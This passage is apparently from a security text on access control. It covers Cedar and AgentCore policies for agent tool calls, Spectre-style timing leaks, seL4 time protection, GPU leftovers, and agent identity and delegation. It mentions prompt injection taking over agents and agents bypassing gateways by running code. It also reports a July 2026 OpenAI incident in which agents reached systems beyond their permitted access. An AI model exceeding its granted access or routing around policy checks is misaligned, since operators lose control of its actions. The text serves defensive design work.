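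In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe a model of Cedar itself, also written in Lean. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 for the production code, which is in Rust because more programmers know it and it has more libraries. They proved that the model denies a request unless a permit policy applies, that forbid policies always override permit policies, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. They also proved that if the validator, which checks policies before use, accepts a policy, and the application's data has the declared format, that policy will never fail with a type error. Cedar skips policies that fail, so a forbid policy with "pwner" typed for "owner" could let through requests it was meant to block. The validator catches the typo before the policy is used.

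The proofs don't cover the Rust code. The team judged that the tools for verifying Rust weren't ready, so every day they run millions of random policies and requests through both versions and compare the results. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, and random testing, including these comparisons, uncovered 21 more. For example, the two versions measured the length of a text differently because one counted bytes. The team dropped the length feature because it would have confused users too.

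Random testing also misses bugs. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine that it missed, including an error in how the Rust code decided whether something belongs to a group, which many access decisions depend on. It also missed an endless loop in the validator, which the team found while trying to prove that no such loop existed. The team has fixed all of these, but Cedar's production code still has weaker assurance than AWS's own authorization software, whose implementation has a proof.

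### Why the 1976 theorem does not rule this out

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a permission will ever leak. Zelkova and Cedar's tools solve an easier problem. They check what a fixed set of policies allows, which is like examining every cell of one access matrix without working out how the matrix could change. If a policy lets Zhang create users and write their policies, a solver can show that he may do so. It doesn't work out everything those users could then do, so the analysis has to run again after each change.

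The policies have to be fixed, and their language has to be simple enough for a solver to compare any two of them. Rego, for example, is too complex for this.

### Policies for agents' tool calls

AWS began applying Cedar to agents in December 2025, when *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a gateway that intercepts each tool call and checks it against Cedar policies. The feature left preview in March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS says that once an administrator attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. The policies are outside the agent's code, so a prompt injection that takes over the model doesn't change them.

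Administrators can write rules in plain language, which the service translates into Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then checks the result against the tools' descriptions and uses automated reasoning to flag policies that seem too broad or too narrow, or whose conditions can never hold. Policies can depend on the user and the details of the call, so a policy could let the document assistant send email only within the company.

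Suppose the company's addresses end in `@example.com` and the translated policy permits any address matching `*example.com`. That pattern also matches `thief@notexample.com`. A solver would find this address if somebody asked whether the assistant can write to anyone outside the company. The policy is valid Cedar, and a proof can establish exactly what it permits, but unless somebody asks that question, the proof can't show that the administrator meant something else.

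An agent's permissions should also depend on whom it is working for. Companies often use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access through a token. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, and that an agent passing work to a second agent needs tokens nested inside tokens. They instead add delegation to the company's existing policies without rewriting them. In simplified form, an agent's request must pass three tests:

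> allowed = (the user may do it) ∧ (every delegation from user to agent is valid) ∧ (the resource is within the delegated scope)

A user might let an agent edit proposals but not budgets, or let a delegation expire after ten seconds. Each further delegation must be narrower than the last. Ibrahim and Li proved that adding these rules preserves the existing policies. They also measured the extra time the rules add on large artificial examples, which may not resemble a real company's policies. Progent, a research system, goes further and fits the policy to a single task.

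Surapani and colleagues identify two main unsolved problems for agents: enforcing decisions while the agent runs, and limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions. AWS's gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. If the document assistant can also run code with internet access and holds a credential for the contract store, it can contact the store directly, and no Cedar policy applies.

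The second problem arises even when every call goes through the gateway, because each formula describes a single request. A policy might reasonably let the assistant read any contract and send email to any colleague. The assistant could then read a thousand contracts and send them to someone who should have seen only one. A solver would confirm that the policy allows each step.

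## 2018 to 2026: hardware leaks and the assumptions behind isolation proofs

An authorizer can refuse a program's request for data, but this achieves little if the program can infer the data another way. In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that let programs do this on widely used processors, even when the software had no bugs.

Both attacks exploit speculation. Fetching a value from main memory is slow, so instead of waiting, the processor predicts what the program will do next and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results but does not undo changes to the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

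*An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) gives an example of vulnerable code, which in simplified form is:

> if x < length of list1, then set y = list1[x] and read list2[y × 4096]

The check keeps x within list1, so the code is correct. An attacker who can choose x proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of x, so the processor comes to expect that the check will pass.
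2. The attacker then supplies an x far beyond the end of list1, chosen to land on a secret byte. Suppose the byte is 83.
3. While waiting for the length of list1, the processor guesses that the check will pass. It reads 83 and fetches list2[83 × 4096] into the cache.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards y, but the entry from list2 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries that the processor could have fetched. Entry 83 is the fastest, so the secret is 83.

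*Spectre Attacks* (2018) compares the vulnerable code to a confused deputy. Like Hardy's compiler, the victim has permission to read the secret, and the attacker chooses what it reads. The paper describes using this method to read a victim program's entire memory and to escape a browser's sandbox with code in a web page. With Meltdown, a program on an affected processor could speculatively read the kernel's memory directly, because the processor used the value before acting on the failed permission check.

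### Why the proofs did not exclude this

Software relies on a processor's instruction set, which defines the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Isolation proofs used models at this level of detail or a more abstract one, which omitted caches and speculative execution. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges, for example, that seL4's verification has no concept of time. Spectre did not contradict the seL4 theorems, but nobody could have discovered it from these models, because it leaks data through hardware behavior they omitted.

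The hypervisor with two separate ticket counters shows the difference. Virtual machine B saw only its own counter, so A did not interfere with B. Now suppose that B also has a clock and that the cache has room for only one counter. Reading a counter takes 1 tick if it is in the cache and 100 if it isn't, and B's counter is in the cache at the start:

| Sequence of *next* commands | B sees | Same, with A's commands deleted |
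|---|---|---|
| B | ticket 1 after 1 tick | ticket 1 after 1 tick |
| A, B | ticket 1 after 100 ticks | ticket 1 after 1 tick |

The second row violates noninterference, although the hypervisor's code is the same as before. Only the definition of what B can observe has changed.

*Granite* (2026) describes a surge of timing vulnerabilities since Spectre and Meltdown. According to *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023), one of them, Foreshadow, exposed the entire contents of Intel's enclaves and the key that processors use to authenticate them. *Core slicing* also quotes Intel's position that side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, "can't be eliminated".

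### Six assumptions

A typical isolation proof makes at least six assumptions about things outside it:

- **The compiler translates the program correctly.** The seL4 team checks its compiler's output automatically, but the check ignores the exact order of memory accesses. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, point out that a compiler may change this order, which matters for the cache.
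- **The processor behaves like its model.** On some processors, multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others, as *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) notes. A leakage contract lists everything that may affect timing, such as the addresses a program reads, so programmers know where not to use secrets. *Granite* offers a method for proving that a processor's circuit design obeys its contract. *SCHERI* (2026) addresses speculation in CHERI, a processor design with built-in capabilities, but excludes attacks that measure power use or electromagnetic emissions.
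- **The start-up code prepares the machine correctly.** Some systems record a hash of each program they load at start-up and sign the record, so customers can check which code ran. The code may still have flaws. AMD's firmware for protecting virtual machines from the cloud provider had serious ones, according to Zhou and colleagues.
- **Devices write only where they should.** A component called an IOMMU can restrict which memory each device reaches, if trusted software sets the limits.
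- **The configuration is what the administrator intended.** Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation*, present Tyche, a small program that controls access to a machine's memory. It gives customers a signed report of which memory is theirs alone and which they share, so they can check before sending any data.
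- **The specification means what its readers think it means.** seL4's manual describes what each call to the kernel does, but Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that nobody had proved that the specification matches these descriptions. Another team had already verified part of a library for seL4 by assuming such a match. Sison's group has almost finished the missing proofs for a few calls. Calls that wait for another program are especially difficult, because almost anything can happen in the meantime.

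*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) looked for failures of this kind in three verified systems that coordinate several computers. It found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Most were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. The others were in specifications and verification tools, including a tool that could report success when the prover had crashed. Because the bugs were concentrated in a small part of the trusted code, the researchers could build a testing tool for that part, which detected 13 of the 16.

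### Time protection in seL4

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, argued that operating systems should prevent leaks through timing as strictly as they protect memory. A spy program can fill a cache with its own data, let another program run, and then time its own reads. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used. An experimental version of seL4 prevents this with five measures:

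- **Clearing.** When the processor switches between partitions, the kernel empties the small caches inside the processor core and erases the records behind its guesses.
- **Colouring.** In larger caches, an item's address determines where it can go. The kernel can therefore sort memory into groups, called colours, that never compete for cache space. If the cache has size S, each item has w possible places and memory comes in pages of size P, there are S/(wP) colours. For example, a 256 KB cache with eight places per item and 4 KB pages has eight colours, so two partitions could have four each.
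- **Separate kernels.** Each partition has its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code also leaves traces in the cache.
- **Padding.** Clearing a cache takes longer when a program has changed more data. The kernel therefore always waits as long as the slowest case would take.
- **Separate interrupts.** A device used by one partition cannot interrupt another.

When programs with coloured memory shared a kernel, one could still send another 395 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in under a second. Using separate kernels reduced the leak from 0.79 bits per attempt to 0.0006.

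With half the cache, most test programs ran less than 2% slower on an x86 processor, the type in most servers, and less than 1% slower on an Arm processor. Switching between partitions took about 30 microseconds, up from about one or less. On x86, one cache channel still leaked information, probably because the kernel could not reset the mechanism that fetches data the processor expects a program to need.

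Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors the group tested all lacked a way to clear some of their internal state. Hardware researchers have since given an open-source RISC-V processor an instruction to clear such state. According to Buckley and colleagues, the instruction increases the chip's area by 0.4% and takes no longer than clearing the innermost data cache, which time protection requires anyway.

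Proving that time protection works is difficult because nobody knows the order in which a processor will access memory. Buckley and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking only the set of addresses that a partition might access. They proved that if this set stays within the partition's own memory, and the hardware clears or divides everything else, no order of accesses can leak information to another partition. Someone still has to prove that seL4 meets the theorem's conditions.

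The work has already exposed a flaw in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues tried to hide each partition's use of shared kernel data by reading all of it at every switch. This doesn't reliably put the cache into a known state, because the result depends on the hardware's eviction policy, which manufacturers generally don't publish.

*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the proof for seL4's abstract specification was still in progress. The first approach had left more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, so the team switched to one that disturbs them less. The planned proof covers partitions that never communicate. Even one-way communication is difficult because the receiver changes the cache when it reads shared memory, and the sender can detect the change. Copying the data between separate areas of memory prevents this but adds about 19%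 to 34% overhead per page. Padding also requires a reliable figure for the kernel's worst-case execution time, which Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues are still working to establish (*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, 2026).

### Separate cores for separate tenants

A simpler way to stop customers from spying on each other through a processor core is never to let them share one. Zhou and colleagues observe that Amazon and Microsoft already give most rented virtual machines whole cores and a fixed amount of memory, so the hypervisor does little except keep customers apart. Their design, core slicing, removes it from the customers' cores:

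1. Management software chooses cores, memory and devices for a new customer.
2. A small trusted program checks that no other customer has any of them, and resets the cores.
3. A trusted loader sets registers on each core that limit what it can access, and locks them until the next reset.
4. The customer's operating system starts, with full control of its cores but no way to change the limits.

Programs ran as fast as on a machine without a hypervisor, whereas two of the test workloads lost 10% and 12% of their performance in ordinary virtual machines. The extra circuits increased the size of a small RISC-V design by less than 5%, and the trusted software had 4,826 lines of code. The main drawback is inflexibility. A customer who needs a tenth of a core has to take a whole one, and the provider can't move a customer's running workload to another machine. Each customer also needs unbroken stretches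 of memory. In two months of records from a Microsoft data centre, fewer than 0.3% of virtual machines would have failed to start if each had needed a single stretch, and none would have failed if each could have used three.

Customers still share the connections to memory and, unless the hardware can divide them, the outer caches. The CrossTalk attack leaks data between cores. The design also needs hardware that mainstream processors lack. The x86 prototype provided no security and served only to measure speed, and the RISC-V board could not reset an individual core.

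### A processor with proved timing isolation

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, proved isolation for the circuits of a processor, including their timing. Their definition resembles Rushby's picture of a separate computer in each box. Programs on one machine must behave, as far as anyone can observe, as if each ran on its own air-gapped machine, meaning one with no connection to the others except those the rules allow. In simplified form, a machine running m programs is secure if there are m separate machines, each starting with only its own program's secrets, such that

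> output(t) = join(output₁(t), …, outputₘ(t)) for every clock cycle t

whatever the outside world does. The function "join" combines the outputs by fixed rules, for example by taking what goes to a USB port only from the program that controls the port. If one program could delay another's output by even a single cycle, the equation would fail.

In the definition, a new machine replaces the old one whenever a core switches to another program, and the new machine receives only the items on a list, such as the contents of main memory. This applies denial by default to hardware state. The definition does not mention caches or guesses, so it also rules out leaks through parts of the circuit that nobody has yet thought to attack.

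The design has two RISC-V cores that take fixed turns to use the memory, and each core clears its internal state before switching programs. The proof does not require the processor to calculate correctly, because a core that adds numbers wrongly can still be isolated. This makes the design easier to change. Adding a better predictor took about a day and left the main proof untouched, while adding caches took three to four weeks. The version with caches has 2,850 lines of design and 17,750 lines of proof.

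Lau and colleagues give no figures for speed or chip area, but fixed turns waste memory capacity whenever a core has nothing to fetch. Clearing the caches also takes time, and the duration can reveal what the program was doing. Padding would prevent that, but they warn the delay may be unacceptable. The proof doesn't cover physical attacks or availability, and in the basic design a hostile program can keep its core forever. They chose a processor just complicated enough to be interesting, so the result shows that such proofs are possible but doesn't apply to any processor in a data centre.

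### Graphics processors and other accelerators

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which have their own memory and caches. Cloud providers can assign a whole GPU to one customer or divide it into several virtual devices. An IOMMU does not control what happens inside the GPU, so customers who share one GPU depend on its hardware, firmware and drivers to keep them apart.

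This separation has failed on some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, showed that these GPUs did not clear a small working memory between programs. A spy program could read what a language model had left there and reconstruct its answers to another user, without measuring time. On an ordinary processor, seL4's confidentiality proof rules out such leftovers in any memory the kernel manages, but the proof's model does not cover a GPU's internal memory.

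Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts data on its way to the chip and lets customers check the firmware version, but customers still have to trust the chip and its firmware. Ghosn and colleagues used Tyche to protect a language model's weights from its users and the users' prompts from the model's owner, with a slowdown of about 2%. But Tyche assumes that all physical devices are trustworthy and does not track shared caches.

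None of these proofs covers a GPU. Until one does, the cautious choice is to give each GPU to one customer at a time and clear its memory before the next customer uses it. This leaves an expensive chip idle whenever that customer has no work to run.

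## 2023 to 2026: giving each AI component its own account

A program can have a processor core to itself and still sign in with somebody else's credential. Suppose Priya, who manages supplier contracts, starts using the document assistant. She can open the contracts and letters folders and a spreadsheet of her team's salaries, and she can email anyone. The company can let the assistant's tool runner sign in with Priya's password or token. It can have the tool runner use the general "automation" service account, which the nightly backup and the invoice importer already use. Or it can create an account that only the tool runner uses.

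| Arrangement | Who appears in the log | What a stolen credential reaches | How to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's credentials | Priya | Everything Priya can do, including reading salaries and emailing outsiders | Change her password and end her sessions, which also interrupts her work |
| Shared service account | "automation", which could be any of three programs | Everything that any of the three programs needs | Replace the credential in all three programs |
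| Its own account | The tool runner | Whatever the company has allowed the tool runner to do | Disable one account |

If a contract is deleted while the tool runner is using Priya's credentials, the log shows Priya's name, and nobody can prove whether she or the assistant deleted it. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this is a particular problem for financial transactions and health records, where an organisation must be able to show who did what. The post also describes a less obvious way for an agent to borrow someone's access. Programmers often run an agent on their own computer under their own user account. Even without a password, the agent can do whatever they can and read any keys they have left in their files.

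A separate account only partly solves the logging problem, because the log now shows the tool runner but not the employee who asked for the deletion. The account may also need broad access. If the assistant serves 400 employees and opens documents on its own authority, its account must be able to open every document that any of them may see. That makes its credential much more valuable to a thief than Priya's password. The solution is to give the tool runner its own identity but have it borrow a small part of each user's permissions when it needs them.

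### How common each arrangement is

The available figures come from surveys by or for companies that sell identity products. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, asked organisations how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts. Of the respondents, 52% said an application or workload identity, 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity for the agent and 31% a human user's identity. These add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), the survey had 228 responses. The vendor Aembit paid for it and helped write the questions.

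The "two-thirds" in that title is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes everyone who didn't say they could distinguish the two "very clearly". 69% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. The answers about credentials are more worrying, because a third of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed. Only 29% were very confident that they could quickly cut off a misbehaving agent.

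Other vendor surveys also suggest that credentials last too long. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, 44% of respondents used or planned to use static API keys for agents. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request, and a static one works until somebody replaces it. In a 2026 survey by the password company 1Password of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, 40% of developers gave agents access that outlasted the task, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*.

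Convenience probably explains much of this. Copying an existing key takes a minute, while 43% of respondents in Baron's survey estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent took one to ten days of work.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales, made by Salesloft. Customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' records of their own customers. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, so it did not need anyone's password. In 2025, thieves stole the tokens:

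1. Between March and June, the thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.
2. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce customers. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that they then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services, such as AWS.
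3. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the notice did not mention a theft.
4. On 26 August, Google published a warning. Two days later it added that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts.

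Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

Drift's separate identity helped with the response. Investigators could search the logs for activity by the Drift connection, and Salesforce could cut Drift off everywhere without locking out any employees. In Google's email service, the thieves could reach only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift. But the identity did little to limit the damage at Salesforce, because the tokens gave access to support cases, user lists and sales records in bulk. Short-lived access tokens might not have helped either, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires.

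Revoking the tokens also did not disable the passwords and keys that the thieves had already found in the data. A customer who had pasted an AWS key into a support case needed to replace that key, but the notice of 20 August gave no reason to look for one.

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, many research workloads shared a credential, and agents reached systems they were not meant to reach. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the most serious part of the incident, so this change was not enough by itself.

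Most of the changes that followed concern networks. OpenAI is restricting research workloads to a list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another system, except by using a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Other workloads may use that service to fetch live pages only with OpenAI's case-by-case approval. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce these limits, and OpenAI has added controls to stop workloads from changing their own limits. High-risk code must also run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the virtual machine and another around the whole cluster.

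OpenAI is extending its monitoring of accounts and permissions across its research systems, and it is building a tool to stop evaluations by type of workload, agent or task. Its published plan does not mention giving each workload a separate credential. Separate credentials would let staff see which workload had made a request and cut off only that one.

### Acting for a user by token exchange

OAuth already has a way for a program to act for a user without the user's password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade one token for another. When Priya asks the assistant to summarise a contract, the exchange could work like this:

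1. Priya signs in, and the assistant receives a token that identifies her.
2. The tool runner sends this token to the authorization server, which issues the company's tokens. It also sends a token that identifies itself, and asks for permission to read contracts.
3. The server checks that the tool runner may act for Priya and issues a new token.
4. The tool runner presents the new token to the document store, which checks it and returns the contract.

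The new token might contain the following:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Priya |
| Actor | Tool runner |
| Intended recipient | Document store |
| Scope | Read contracts |
| Expires | 10:05 |

The standard supports both delegation and impersonation. This example is delegation, because the token names both Priya and the tool runner. With impersonation, the token names only Priya, and the document store can't distinguish it from a token she obtained herself. Impersonation works with older services that expect a single name, but the log again records Priya as responsible.

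Let U be what Priya may do, A the most that the tool runner may ever do for anyone, and S the scope of the token. The document store should then apply this rule:

> allowed = U ∩ A ∩ S

Priya may read her team's salaries, but they are outside A, so the tool runner can't read them for her. If a colleague with no access to the contract asks for a summary, the contract is outside that colleague's U, so the assistant can't become a confused deputy by using its own wider access. The rule works only if U is checked when the request is made. A document store that checks the scope but not the subject would let the colleague read any contract.

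Anyone who intercepts this token can use it, as with SPIFFE's tokens. To prevent this, NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes the program prove with each request that it holds a matching private key.

### Shrinking permission along a chain

Agents increasingly pass parts of a task to other agents. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to compare two contracts with a Norwegian supplier and draft a letter about the price. The assistant gives the comparison to a reading agent, which sends one Norwegian page to a translation agent. The permissions could shrink as follows:

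| Who holds the permission | May read | May write | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Contracts, letters, her team's salaries | Contracts, letters | When she leaves the job |
| Assistant, for Priya | Contracts, letters | New drafts of letters | 10:30 |
| Reading agent | The two contracts | Nothing | 10:10 |
| Translation agent | One page of one contract | Nothing | 10:05 |

If P₀ is what Priya may do, Aₖ is the most that the agent at step k may ever do, and Sₖ is what its subtask needs, then the permission at each step is:

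> Pₖ = Pₖ₋₁ ∩ Aₖ ∩ Sₖ

Each Pₖ is therefore contained in the one before it. Likewise, no agent's permission should outlast that of the agent that granted it. If a prompt injection in the page takes over the translation agent, the attacker gains access only to that page, which they may well have written.

Token exchange doesn't automatically narrow permissions. The authorization server has to compare each request with the token being exchanged and refuse any request for broader permissions. An agent shouldn't make this comparison, because an attacker may control the agent. Working out Sₖ is also difficult, and researchers have built separate systems to fit permissions to a task.

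A token can record the whole chain by listing the translation agent as the current actor and the earlier agents inside that entry. Under the exchange standard, however, a service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Investigators can therefore use the record to trace how a request reached the document store, but the company can't use it to refuse requests that have passed through an agent it distrusts.

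Revoking access takes longer in a chain of agents. If Priya stops the assistant at 10:02, the reading agent's token may still work until 10:10, because a service can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. The company can make tokens expire sooner, or it can have the document store check every request with a central service. The second option stops access almost immediately, but if the central service fails, everything that depends on it fails too.

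Data can leak even when permissions shrink correctly along the chain, because the formula limits only what each agent may do directly. The reading agent can't send email, but it returns the text of the contracts to the assistant, which may pass the text to an agent that can.

### Accounts for the document assistant

The five accounts in the background section gave each part of the assistant sensible permissions. A tighter design splits the retrieval index in two, because the part that reads every document at night should not also answer employees' questions. It also moves control over whether new weights are used from the training job to a small release job.

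| Component | Permitted actions | Forbidden actions | Credential lifetime | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Read the current weights; send a question to the search service with the user's token | Change weights; open document folders; reach the internet | 1 hour, renewed automatically | Head of AI systems |
| Embedding job | Read the contracts and letters folders; write the index | Answer questions; read payroll; send email | One night's run | Records manager |
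| Search service | Read the index; return passages from documents the user may open | Change the index; open document folders | 1 hour, renewed automatically | Records manager |
| Tool runner | Exchange a user's token for a narrower one; use it to open or draft documents and send email inside the company | Open any document without a user's token; delete documents; read weights | 1 hour for its own credential; 5 minutes for each user's token | Head of office software |
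| Training job | Read approved examples; save a new version of the weights | Read live documents; replace the current weights; reach the internet | The length of the run | Head of AI systems |
| Release job | Make a saved version current after two people approve it | Read, copy or change weights | 10 minutes, for one release | Head of security |
| Weight store | Send weights to the accounts on its list; add entries to the access log | Open connections to other parts; edit or delete log entries | 1 day, renewed automatically | Head of security |

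The lifetimes are a matter of judgement. A five-minute token suits the tool runner, which reads untrusted text and usually finishes an action in seconds, but would be a nuisance for the embedding job, which runs all night. With one-hour credentials, the assistant stops if the service that renews them is down for more than an hour. One respondent to the 1Password survey described a major outage involving an agent with an expired credential. The outage took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no logs for non-human accounts.

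The search service needs the user's token because the index contains copies of documents, and the service must check whether the user may open the original before it returns a passage. If it relied on permissions that the embedding job had copied the night before, an employee who lost access to a contract in the morning could still read it through the assistant until the job ran again.

Every account has an owner who decides what it may do and removes permissions it no longer needs. In Baron's survey, no single department was responsible for agents' access in most organisations. Security teams were the most common answer, at 28%, and 9% of respondents said there was no clear owner. Jason Meller of 1Password told Help Net Security that whoever authorises an agent's access should be accountable for how the agent uses it. Such accountability gives owners a good reason to refuse broad requests,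 but it seems harsh on an owner who approved a narrow permission that an agent then used in a way nobody expected.

An owner's regular review also guards against what Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, calls "authority drift". This happens when a developer connects the agent to one more tool to solve an urgent problem and nobody checks the agent's total access.

### Access to model weights

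The assistant's weights are valuable to the company, but the weights of the most advanced models are a much bigger target. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't revoke the copy.

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it and set up programmes to detect insider threats. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) was more specific. It advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces through which programs use the weights.

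That last recommendation matters because limits on people don't apply to the inference server, which has to read the weights whenever it starts. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for its most capable model at the time. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and the company limited the rate at which data could leave its secure systems. The rate limit relies on the weights being a large file. If they take up a terabyte and outgoing traffic can't exceed 10 megabits per second, copying them takes more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. An answer to a user's question is only a few kilobytes, so the limit hardly affects normal use.

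Anthropic did not claim that its standard would stop sophisticated insiders. Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder for a single employee, but not for two who cooperate or for someone who controls the software that checks for that approval.

### Guidance from NIST and six national agencies

In February 2026, NIST began planning a project on identity for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Another is whether a user who is allowed to see several pieces of data is also allowed to see what an agent produces by combining them. For example, if Priya is allowed to know a department's total salary bill and the salaries of all but one of its members, an agent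 could work out the last salary.

The paper lists existing standards the project might use, including OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The project excludes agents from untrusted outsiders and systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer. It would therefore cover the document assistant's tool runner, but not a version of the assistant that only searched and answered.

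In a later blog post that draws on public comments on the paper, NIST criticises credential sharing, long-lived keys, overly broad access and too much reliance on human approval. People who receive a stream of approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending someone sign-in requests until the person accepts one. One possible remedy mentioned in the post is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

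US officials disagree about how much human approval is practical. At an October 2026 event covered by MeriTalk (2026), Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be involved. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies had enough staff for this and preferred to rely on restricted privileges and monitoring. Rojas would not give an agent an employee's privileges.

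The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK and two from the US co-wrote. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. Its advice on accounts includes the following:

- **Identity.** Each agent should be a separate principal with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in it.
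- **Credentials.** Agents should use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and should get credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them.
- **Checks.** A central service should check identity and permission for every request. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a support agent relies on permissions that it checked only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises one of its components can use functions that should have needed a new check.
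- **Delegation.** Agents must not change their own privileges. Any delegation needs approval, or else an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.
- **Separation.** Different agents should plan, read and act, and none of them should be able to write to the logs.

A separate account does not stop an agent from using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose an agent that installs software updates can write anywhere on a company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them. The agent's own account permits the deletion. Under the rule U ∩ A ∩ S, the deletion would fail because the employee has no permission to delete the logs.

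The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to approve moderately risky actions. This is a weak safeguard if the agents all run on the same model, because text that misleads one may mislead the others. The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an assistant that reads contracts, and many of the security and infrastructure agents that respondents to Baron's survey already use.

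### Are the existing identity standards enough?

In its blog post, NIST calls today's standards the foundation for future agent protocols. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which describes how to apply or extend existing standards to agents and defines no new protocols. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has adopted the document as a starting point. The six engineers who wrote it work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Several of these companies sell products based on the existing standards, so they have a commercial reason to keep them.

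Token exchange can name an actor, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that there is no consistent way to describe delegation across the three kinds of token that a request may involve as it moves between organisations. There is also no standard way to state whether an actor is a person, an agent or an ordinary program. Two companies could therefore both follow the standards and still be unable to read each other's delegation chains. McGuinness proposes to fix this with an addition to OAuth, which supporters of the existing standards would also recommend.

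A commenter on NIST's post from the company Hushmesh argued that anyone who accepts an agent's credential must also trust the operators, key management and infrastructure of the organisation that runs the agent. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several companies work together. Hushmesh is developing a new kind of cryptographic identifier that would let others verify them. Drift's customers did depend on the security of Salesloft's development platform, which they could not inspect. But a better identifier would not have removed the broad access that made the stolen tokens so useful.

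Another commenter objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Every identity standard has this limitation.

Within a single company, there is little reason to wait for new standards. Separate accounts, short-lived credentials and narrow scopes are already available, and the shared credential at OpenAI and the broad tokens at Drift did not result from a missing standard. There is more reason to develop new standards for agents that cross from one company to another, because the second company has to decide how far to trust a chain of delegation it did not create.

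## 2025 to 2026: limiting an agent's privileges to the current task

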